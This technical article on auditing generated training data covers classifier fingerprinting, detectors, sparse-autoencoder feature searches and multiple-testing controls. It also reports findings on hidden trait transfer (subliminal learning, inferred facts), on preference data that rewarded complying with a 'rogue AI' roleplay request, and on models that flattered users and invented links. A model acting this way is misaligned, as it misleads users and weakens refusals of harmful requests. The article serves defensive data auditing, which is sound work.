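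High accuracy could come from a flaw in the test, such as copies of the same text in the training and held-out sets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, used a control that would help to rule this out. They trained networks to tell three large image datasets apart, with 84.7% accuracy, and then trained networks to tell apart random parts of a single dataset. The networks could learn the second task only by memorising individual training images, which became unworkable as the number of images grew. An auditor can run the same control by splitting the reference in two.

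### Which model wrote this?

Sun and colleagues applied the same method to the output of language models. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 the same prompts and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. The classifier identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also trained and tested a new classifier on each altered version of the responses.

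| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is almost enough to identify which model wrote a text, but the model is still easy to identify after translation changes every word. A developer who has one model paraphrase another's text to remove its style should therefore expect much of what identifies the original model to remain.

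A model fine-tuned on another model's responses also picks up recognizable traits of that model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies' responses apart 98.9% of the time.

Later studies found the same kind of differences between models, with some exceptions. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) correctly identified which of six public base models had produced a text 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Mansour and Heckel classified responses from newer chat models and found most pairs easy to separate, but their small classifier was only 51.3% accurate on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where guessing would give 50%. A stronger classifier reached 70%. Sun and colleagues had separated the same two models with 97.2% accuracy using a different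 set of prompts, so the result of a classifier test can depend heavily on the prompts. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek-V3's training data may have included GPT-4o's answers to the prompts they used.

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of four sampling methods had produced a response from the same Llama model. For any two methods, accuracy was between 50.0% and 59.6%. With five temperatures to choose from, it was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. This negative result matters especially for dataset audits because sampling temperature directly affects how varied a dataset is. A low temperature favours common answers, but a higher temperature could easily have produced any one of them, so a single response is weak evidence of which temperature was used.

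### Mixtures of the same sources

Mansour and Heckel describe the general form of this problem as a fundamental limitation of their method. If two datasets draw on the same sources in different proportions, a classifier that is given one text at a time must often be wrong.

Suppose sources A and B are perfectly distinguishable. Dataset X has 60% of its items from A and 40% from B, while dataset Y has 50% from each. Given an item from A, the best guess is X, which has more of them, and given an item from B, the best guess is Y. With equal numbers of items from the two datasets, the accuracy is

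$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

No classifier, however large, can do better on single items. But in samples of 1,000 items from each dataset, the first should contain about 600 items from A and the second about 500. The standard error of the difference is about 22 items, so the gap of 100 is 4.5 standard errors. If the datasets had the same proportions, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100,000 tries.

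Pooling the evidence also makes it easy to tell which dataset a group of items came from. Guessing X when more than 55 of 100 items come from source A is right about 84% of the time. With 1,000 items and a cutoff of 550, the guess is right about 99.9% of the time.

A classifier test can still detect the difference between X and Y, because 55% accuracy is above chance. Confirming the difference takes about 780 held-out items, by the same calculation as for the female leads. If source B consisted of refusals, the student trained on Y would refuse 50% of the time instead of 40%, and users would probably notice. A developer who considers 55% close to a coin toss could miss this and conclude that the datasets are almost the same.

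The labels don't have to be perfect. If a model assigns items to their sources with 90% accuracy, it will label 58% of X and 50% of Y as coming from A. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but 1,000 items from each dataset are usually still enough to detect it. An auditor who knows the error rate can also calculate the true share of A in X, which is $(0.58 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.6$.

### Differences that don't matter

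With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If each dataset has 100,000 independent examples, a test at the 5% level will detect the difference between 50% and 50.5% more often than not. No generated dataset has exactly the same distribution as human writing, so a test with enough examples will reject the null hypothesis even if the difference doesn't affect the student.

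High classifier accuracy doesn't show that a difference is important either. Mansour and Heckel trained a model on each of their seven datasets and measured its perplexity on the others. Of the other six, DCLM-Baseline was the easiest to tell from FineWeb-Edu (98.5% accuracy), while FineWeb was among the hardest (78.1%). But models trained on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb had the same perplexity on FineWeb-Edu, 28.9. DCLM-Baseline is so recognisable partly because the tool used to extract its text often put line breaks between sentences. Other differences did affect perplexity. A model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 53.1 on DCLM-Baseline, compared with 32.3 for a model trained on DCLM-Baseline itself.

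Models trained on identical data can still differ detectably. Suzuki and colleagues trained three models on the same text with different random seeds, which changed their starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier identified which of the three had written a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The differences seem to be mostly in word frequencies, and Suzuki and colleagues consider them unlikely to cause significant practical problems. A developer who compares students trained on two datasets should therefore also compare students trained on the same dataset with different seeds, to see how much difference the seed alone makes.

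It makes more sense to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is then that the difference is at least that large, rather than zero, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* develops such tests for whole distributions. For a single rate near 50% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within 2 points of zero. That takes about 3,400 examples from each dataset, even if the two observed rates are identical. An ordinary test on 100 examples might find no significant difference only because it had little chance of detecting one.

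### A reference that shares the fault

A two-sample test measures only the difference between two datasets. If a teacher model names the heroine Elara in 15% of its stories and the reference comes from a model that does the same, the difference is zero and the dataset passes.

Two generated datasets can be similar because the models that produced them were trained on the same data. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' responses apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. An auditor who used one model's responses as the reference for the other's would miss much of what both had learned from ChatGPT.

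A small amount of generated text in a human reference can also hide differences between the teacher and human writing, especially in rare features. Suppose the name Elara appears in 0.1% of human stories and 15% of the teacher's, and a tenth of the reference comes from the teacher. The name then appears in about 1.6% of the reference, so the teacher seems to use it about nine times as often as people do, when the true ratio is 150. The same contamination would lower the MMD by only 10%.

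Text from before chatbots existed avoids this problem, but it also lacks recent events and vocabulary, so a test will find some harmless differences. Comparing the dataset with both an old human reference and a recent one can help separate the two effects.

### Screening a corpus for generated text

*SynthSentry*, from September 2026, tests whether a corpus contains generated text before anyone trains on it, without requiring information about which model might have written the text. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequencies of rare word sequences fall off, and how much the text's predictability scores differ across three small language models. The last measure relies on earlier findings that these scores tend to differ less between models for generated text than for human text.

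The score combines the three measurements into one distance from a sample of clean text. If $f$ contains the measurements for the corpus and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance in the clean sample, the distance is

$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

With a single measurement, this distance would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. The matrix $\Sigma$ accounts for correlations between measurements, so the same evidence isn't counted twice. The distance grows whether a measurement is above or below the mean, so a corpus with an unusually rich vocabulary also scores highly. A high score shows that a corpus is unlike the clean sample, and generated text is only one possible reason.

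The most convincing result in *SynthSentry* supports setting the threshold with clean documents that weren't used to fit the clean distribution. When *SynthSentry* used the same 15 documents for both, the test flagged 21.1% of clean documents in legal, clinical and encyclopedic writing, although the intended rate was 5%. When it set the threshold with 100 separate clean documents, the rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% in every domain. The lesson applies to many audits, but the "clean" documents in every domain except source code came from templates, so the result doesn't establish the false positive rate on real contracts or medical notes.

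Evidence that the score detects generated text is much weaker. A randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a clean one more than 90% of the time for three of the four small models tested, including one tuned to follow instructions, and 81% of the time for the fourth. However, each test used only 12 clean and 12 generated documents, and the results varied by 5 to 15 percentage points with the random seed. The instruction-tuned model had just 135 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about text from current commercial models.

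Combining the measurements didn't help in the main test of severity. Across 36 artificial corpora with different amounts of repetitive text, the vocabulary measure alone had a rank correlation of 0.969 with the true amount, compared with 0.930 for the combined score. The repetitive text came from handwritten templates, which made the task easy for a vocabulary measure, so the combined score might do better on fluent text. *SynthSentry* did not test this at scale or compare its score with existing detectors. It also used no text from repeated rounds of training, so it can't show whether the score tracks model collapse.

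Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms if contamination were rare. Suppose 1% of the sections in a corpus are generated, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Only about 14% of the flagged sections would be generated, so deleting them all would mostly remove human writing.

The overall share is easier to estimate than the status of each section. The detector would flag 5.75% of the corpus, and

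$$\frac{0.0575 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

recovers the true 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were really 6.7%, the highest that *SynthSentry* measured with its better threshold, a corpus with no generated text at all would appear to be 2.3% generated.

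## Searching for differences that nobody specified in advance

A two-sample test can show that a generated dataset differs from its reference without showing how, and comparing rates requires someone to name the feature first. OpenAI, for example, counted goblins because one researcher had asked for it. Other methods search the data and produce a list of candidate differences, such as "these stories mention lighthouses more often". The auditor then tests each one as if a person had suggested it.

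### Summaries of clusters

The simplest method is to cluster the embeddings of the generated and reference texts together, as MAUVE does. The auditor then gives a language model a few texts from each cluster and has it write a one-line description. If a cluster described as "stories about the keepers of remote buildings" holds 4% of the generated stories and 0.1% of the human ones, the auditor has found a difference without having to specify it in advance.

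Embeddings tend to group texts by topic, however, and the difference may not be one of topic. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. (Nick Jiang, the first author, is not the Jiang of *Artificial Hivemind*.) The clusters were about time and speed, money, and counting objects. An embedding model instructed to represent the style of reasoning produced nearly the same groups. Neither set of clusters would have helped an auditor find out whether a teacher model always explains its reasoning in the same way.

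The descriptions can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested them by asking a language model to assign each text to a cluster using only the descriptions. The model put 98% of the texts about counting objects back in their original cluster, but only 42% of those about time and speed.

A summary can easily leave out a minority feature. In one pipeline that Jiang and colleagues tested, the summarising model received only the five items nearest the centre of each cluster. If 10% of a cluster's items have a feature and those five are typical of the cluster, two or more of the five will have it only about 8% of the time.

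### Proposals from a language model

A language model can also read samples from both datasets and suggest how they differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, which could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once. GPT-3 was shown five texts from each dataset at a time, and 60 proposals were collected. A second model, UnifiedQA, checked each proposal on a larger set of texts, one text at a time. Comparing the share of texts that fit the description in each dataset gives the size of the difference. The first model can guess freely because the second model's checks identify bad guesses. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026), a paper on comparing image datasets, reports 76% agreement between the method and people.

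A feature that occurs in 1% of a dataset's texts has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in two or more of five random texts. The researchers therefore chose texts that were especially representative of the difference between the datasets. In a follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3 up to 25 texts from each dataset, drawn at random from the most representative 5%. Choosing texts this way exaggerates the difference, so its real size can be measured only by counting how often the feature occurs in other texts.

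GPT-3 often proposed statements about a whole collection, which a checker can't apply to one text. In the 2023 version, GPT-3 therefore rewrote each proposal as a description of a single text. This makes counting possible but loses some properties of the whole collection, such as "these stories resemble one another", which has no equivalent for a single story. The search can still find the resemblance if the model names what the stories share, as in "the story is about a lighthouse keeper".

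Newer pipelines compare two answers to the same prompt, so a difference in topics can't affect the comparison. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. They then clustered these differences, summarised each cluster as a hypothesis, and recorded which model showed the behaviour more often. An auditor could use the same procedure to compare two possible teachers, or a teacher with people who answered the same prompts.

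### Thousands of labelled features

A sparse autoencoder makes it possible to label the texts before anyone has a question about them. When a language model reads a text, it represents each token internally as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each number contributes to many meanings, so the list is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the list $x$ into a much longer list $a$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

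$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training chooses the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping $a$ sparse. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $a$ to zero. Because only a few entries can be active on any token, each tends to specialise in something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these entries features. To label a feature, a language model compares ten passages that activate it with ten that don't.

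Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, which the company Goodfire had trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama only processes the texts, which can come from any model or person. A feature counts as present in a text if it is active on at least one token, so each text becomes a row of 65,536 yes-or-no values. To compare two datasets, they calculated the share of texts in each that contain a given feature and subtracted one share from the other.

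The same rows show which features occur together. The usual measure is normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$ and $P(i,j)$ the share with both. It is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that ten texts in 1,000 are in Croatian and all ten contain emojis. If no other text has emojis, the NPMI is 1. If 90 others do, it falls to 0.5, so an association with a common feature is harder to notice.

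Most feature pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting because their meanings are related. For example, texts that mention dogs also mention pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only the high-NPMI pairs whose labels had different meanings. In a sample of internet comments, they found that features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion.

### Known differences and planted associations

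Jiang and colleagues first tested whether the features could recover known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with others, and ordinary chatbot answers with versions in 13 other tones. GPT-5 judged how well the five features with the largest differences in rate matched the true answer, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The features averaged 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. Showing GPT-5 both datasets and asking for the main difference scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the features had no clear advantage when a difference ran through the whole dataset.

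The features did better with small associations. Jiang and colleagues mixed ten generated texts into 990 from the Pile, a large collection of mostly human writing. In separate tests, the ten were Croatian texts full of emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, or conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The features recovered all of these associations. A language model given the same 1,000 texts found the associations when the texts were in some orders and missed them in others, even at a temperature of zero.

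They also planted texts in a collection of 10,000, split the collection into ten batches, and gave the language model one batch at a time. The table shows the number of batches in which the model found the planted association.

| Planted association | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
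| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison favours the feature search over the language model in two ways. The language model could name at most ten associations per batch, while the feature search returned every pair above its thresholds. The researchers also knew what they had planted and picked out the relevant pairs by keyword, counting "Russian" as a match for Croatian. An auditor without that knowledge would have to recognise the important pairs in a long list, and a smaller share of the list was relevant when the planted texts were rarer.

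The features have a clearer advantage in token use. Finding what distinguished each of three models from other leading models took 3.5 million tokens with the features and 25 to 28 million with the two language-model pipelines. For comparisons between two sets of answers, the pipelines used about twice as many tokens as the features. The gap grows with the number of comparisons because the reader processes each text only once. The methods sometimes produced the same findings. For example, the feature search and one of the pipelines both found that Grok-4 ended with an offer of further help about 46 percentage points more often than the model closest to it on that measure.

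#### "I hope it is correct"

The search also found a new association in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompts were associated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. When Jiang and colleagues read the examples, they found maths answers containing the sentence "I hope it is correct." The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the data. A reviewer has no reason to reject such an answer, and a language model that searched the same sample did not report the association.

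Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers one by one. Tülu 3 was most likely to produce the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and it sometimes did so for programming problems too. A Llama model of the same size, tuned by Meta, never produced it. This contrast makes the data a very likely source, but retraining Tülu 3 without those examples, as Murray and colleagues did for the false denials, would be a stricter test.

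### Checks by other researchers

Kempf and colleagues compared the feature search with their own language-model pipeline and tested both on 500 new prompts. Their check is only partly independent because Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers. They scored each hypothesis for frequency $f$, the share of prompts where the behaviour appears, and accuracy $a$, the share of those prompts where the hypothesis predicts the right model. A difference in rates combines the two as $f(2a-1)$, so very different behaviours can produce the same difference. A behaviour that appears in 5% of prompts and always in the predicted model gives 5 percentage points, and so does one that appears in 50% of prompts and in the predicted model 55% of those times.

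The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three experiments, but described differences at different levels of abstraction. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language-model pipeline produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the feature search found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Each method also missed some differences. For example, only the language-model pipeline detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

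In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such hypotheses are useful. Their texts were transcripts of a model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Language-model judges saw two excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came first, with and without a hypothesis. The hypothesis improved their guesses by a statistically significant amount for 26 of 29 groups of related features, 9 of 20 single features, and 3 of 14 hypotheses that a language model wrote from summaries. One excerpt in each pair came from passages chosen to fit the hypothesis, so the result doesn't show how often the hypothesis applies.

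Most of the language model's hypotheses failed this test, although three experts had rated them highly. In a second study with people, Yan and colleagues also found that even features that seemed interesting could be "worse than useless" in practice. Choosing the proposals that sound convincing is therefore a poor way for an auditor to filter them.

### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

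Goodfire has used features to predict the effects of training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studied Dolci, the data used to train Ai2's OLMo models. Dolci's preference data contains about 260,000 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Developers use such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The method reads the pairs through the model that will train on them. It groups features that tend to be active together, and it groups pairs whose answers involve similar features, ignoring which answer was the chosen one. For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, a score $u_{i,m}$ records how much more often those features appear in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. The method then compares the average score inside a group of pairs $B_k$ with the average outside it:

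$$\Delta_{k,m} = E_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - E_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}].$$

The method ignores which answer was chosen when it forms the groups. If it grouped pairs by the differences between chosen and rejected answers, it would be bound to find such differences in every group. Comparing each group with the pairs outside it removes dataset-wide effects, such as chosen answers being longer, which may make many features more common in them.

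To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured how the features in its answers changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), which the researchers attribute partly to each kind often making up only around 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, and the same autoencoder measured both the prediction and the outcome, so these figures don't show how well the method would predict behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

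The most serious finding is that many pairs reward compliance with harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected answer refuses. After DPO, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did better on general benchmarks but refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

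To counter the loss, Bhalla and colleagues adjusted the training objective so that a model gained less from complying. With $r$ the reward implied by the preference data, $s$ a score for the unwanted behaviour and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction, the new reward is

$$r' = r - \lambda s.$$

This restored refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the gain on benchmarks, more consistently than removing examples did.

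The search also found rarer oddities. The trained model praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. It also invented web links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects, and complied with requests for an obscure genre of fan fiction that it would otherwise have declined. The best correction reduced these behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. The model's tendency to write the fan fiction still grew during DPO after the researchers removed the fan-fiction examples. They later found a much larger group of similar stories in the data for an earlier training stage, which suggests that an audit of one file may miss the main source of a behaviour.

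Goodfire sells a product based on this method, so replication by outsiders matters more than usual. The features show what the model detects in the data. What it will learn remains a prediction, though one that succeeded well on Dolci. Goodfire therefore overstates the difference when it argues that its method directly measures what a student will learn, while a language model reading the dataset has to guess. The results of Kempf and colleagues are a reason to run a good language-model pipeline on the same task for comparison.

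### False alarms

Searching thousands of features for differences produces false positives. If two datasets came from exactly the same distribution, testing 65,536 features at the 1% level would flag about 655 of them. A person looking through those 655 would probably find several that seemed to make sense.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, each feature must be tested at a level of 0.05/65,536, or about one in 1.3 million. Distinguishing a 55% rate from a 50% target then takes about 3,350 examples instead of 780.

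Most auditors can tolerate a few false alarms in a long list, and controlling the false-discovery rate limits their expected share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. It then reports the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. Suppose that $q$ is 10% and the procedure reports 400 features. Their p-values are all below about 0.0006, a level that chance alone would reach about 40 times in 65,536 tests, so about 40 of the 400 may be false.

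The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of dependence, but related features often rise and fall together. To avoid this problem, the auditor can shuffle the texts between the two datasets, as in the test for an MMD, repeat the whole search on each shuffle, and count how many features pass by chance. The same control works when a language model does the search, since it will usually propose some differences if asked to. Any difference it reports between two random halves of one dataset is a false alarm.

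Associations between features need even more care, because 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs. A high NPMI can also come from a single shared text. If two features each appear in two texts out of 1,000 and share one of them, their NPMI is about 0.80. Chance alone would produce about 2,000 such pairs among 1,000 features that rare. Requiring each pair to occur together in at least five or ten texts removes nearly all of these pairs.

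#### Confirmation on held-out examples

The most general protection against chance findings is to set aside part of the data before the search begins. The auditor searches the first part, writes down a short list of hypotheses and exactly how to check them, and then tests only those on the second part. For ten hypotheses, testing each at a Bonferroni level of 0.5% keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%. The second part also gives a fairer estimate of how large each difference is, because the search favours features whose differences happen to be inflated in the first part. If the dataset has several answers per prompt, all the answers to a prompt must go into the same part.

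Some published checks are weaker than this. Jiang and colleagues had a language model check each difference between models on the same responses in which it was found. This can catch a bad label but can't rule out a difference that arose by chance. They accepted any difference above one percentage point. With 1,000 independent responses from each model and a behaviour that occurs in 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. Their main findings, at 20 points or more, are far too large to be noise, but the smallest differences on their lists could be.

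Bhalla and colleagues kept only differences that had the same sign in two halves of the data. If the auditor has already picked the largest differences in the whole dataset, neither half is held out, and this check removes few false alarms. A large overall difference seldom comes from two halves with opposite signs. Among pure-noise differences that reach the 1% significance level overall, at least 99% have the same sign in two equal halves.

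### What the search leaves out

Checking results on held-out examples protects against chance findings, but the method still misses differences that the autoencoder has no feature for. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their planted-association test with an autoencoder of about 16,000 features on a smaller model, it recovered none of the associations. None of that autoencoder's feature labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". The main autoencoder also has labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire removed many of the harmful ones, which an auditor looking for harmful content would especially want.

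One way to avoid relying on the dictionary is to locate the difference before describing it. In *LatentDiff*, Flora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two image datasets apart, used it to pick the images most characteristic of each, and had other models describe what those images had in common. Because the descriptions come from open-ended captions, they can include things that no feature represents. The same approach should work for text, though they tested only images.

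A feature's label can also be misleading. When one set of answers was in a more organised style, a leading feature was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content". An auditor who took the label literally would have looked for lessons rather than a difference in style. Features can miss cases too, because a general feature sometimes stays inactive when a more specific one is active. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on text about dogs, so its rate would be too low.

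*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some components kept random values, and the partly random ones did as well on the standard measures of quality. Trained autoencoders also often failed to recover the known features of artificial data. Good scores on the standard measures therefore don't show that a dictionary is fit for an audit. Planting known associations, as Jiang and colleagues did, is a more direct test of what an auditor needs, and running the same test with a partly random autoencoder would show how much the training contributes.

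The reader model may also share the generator's blind spots. Goodfire trained the 65,536-feature dictionary on a million conversations between people and chatbots, so the training data already contained habits common to chatbots. If the dictionary has no separate feature for a phrase that the generator overuses, the phrase won't appear in any comparison. The language model that labels the features or checks the hypotheses can have the same weakness, and a held-out sample won't reveal an error that this model makes every time. Repeating part of the audit with models from other families gives some protection, as do word counts, which don't depend on a model.

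A search of the text can't find what the text doesn't express. Kempf and colleagues included a model that some of them had trained in earlier work to assume that its user was a woman. Both search methods found that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken, but neither found the assumption. When the researchers checked the answers, they saw that the model had never put the assumption into words.

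## Traits and facts that a dataset carries without stating them

A dataset can teach a student model something that none of its examples states. Sometimes a reader could infer the fact by combining the examples in the right way. In stranger cases, a student trained on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model picks up the teacher's preference for a particular animal.

### A city that no example names

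Removing a dangerous fact from training data may not stop a model from learning it if other documents still hint at it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this with harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between known cities and five cities hidden behind code names such as "City 50337". The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as about 16,900 km. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no single example came close to identifying it. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

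Ten models each trained on 25,225 examples, 5,045 for each hidden city. When asked which city a name stood for, they answered correctly 56% of the time on average, although no training example had asked that question. They could also use the city's identity to answer questions about local food, assigning 57% of the probability to the right dish when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

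In another task, each training example showed only coin-flip results, and the hidden fact was the coin's bias. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated answers were often wrong, but those trained on the 80% coin assigned more probability to "0.8". From these probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

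The ability was unreliable. Each dataset also had a single purpose, whereas real training data would mix the hints with unrelated documents. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

In a related 2025 study, cited in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), models trained on centuries-old names for birds sometimes adopted the persona of someone from that period. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes experiments on how models store such inferred facts. Often the model learns something close to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its activations.

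#### Which summary would have found Paris?

A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney fits every point on a circle more than 6,000 km across. A second distance usually narrows the possibilities to the two points where the circles cross, and a third picks one of them. With noisy distances $d_i$ to known cities $c_i$, an auditor can look for the position $x$ that fits best:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_i \bigl(d_i - D(x, c_i)\bigr)^2,$$

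where $D$ is the distance over the Earth's surface. With thousands of distances, the answer would be very close to Paris.

The calculation is easy, but someone has to think of doing it, because no standard report on a dataset would include both the position of an unnamed city and the bias of a coin. Topic counts would show only that the dataset is about geography, and a feature search that labels one text at a time would miss Paris, because no text is about it. For the coin, the right summary would be the share of heads, and an auditor who read only 50 flips would confuse the two coins about one time in five.

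A more general option for an auditor worried about a particular fact is to check whether knowing it makes the examples easier to predict. For example, the distances given for City 50337 are easier to predict if the auditor knows that the city is Paris. Training a trial model and questioning it could also work, but the auditor would again have to know what to ask.

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 relevant examples together in its prompt, but it essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. They didn't let it reason step by step, so this is weak evidence about current models, which could write a program to work out a city's position.

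### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and others reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a trait such as a love of cats from numbers generated by a teacher model, an effect they named subliminal learning. Unlike the distances, which logically imply Paris, a number such as 412 does not imply the trait.

Nief and colleagues repeated the main experiment with open models. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then trained the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

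They trained the students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so a low rank $r$ allows only simple corrections, and $\alpha$ scales them. The table shows how often answers from Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the teacher's animal.

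| Teacher's animal | Before training | After training, rank 8 | After training, best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% | 39.0% (rank 8) |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 20.8% | 50.4% (rank 32) |
| Owl | 1.3% | 10.9% | 21.4% (rank 64) |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 22.8% | 71.9% (rank 128) |

Cloud's group had used rank 8 for its open models and found the effect for only four animals. The effect was stronger and more consistent in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which the group trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Picking the best rank for each animal exaggerates the effect somewhat. Preference for dolphins didn't rise at any rank.

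The student's new preference may not exactly match the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on each teacher's output changed the student's preferences across 30 related traits. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more log-probability than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. An auditor who tested only for the teacher's known preference could therefore miss the largest change.

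### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud's group found that the transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The group also proved that if the two models start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction (summarised in Madl (2026), *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*).

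A short calculation gives the intuition. Let training have changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student learns to match them by minimising squared error, its first step is proportional to $J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$. The part of this step that lies in the teacher's direction is proportional to

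$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

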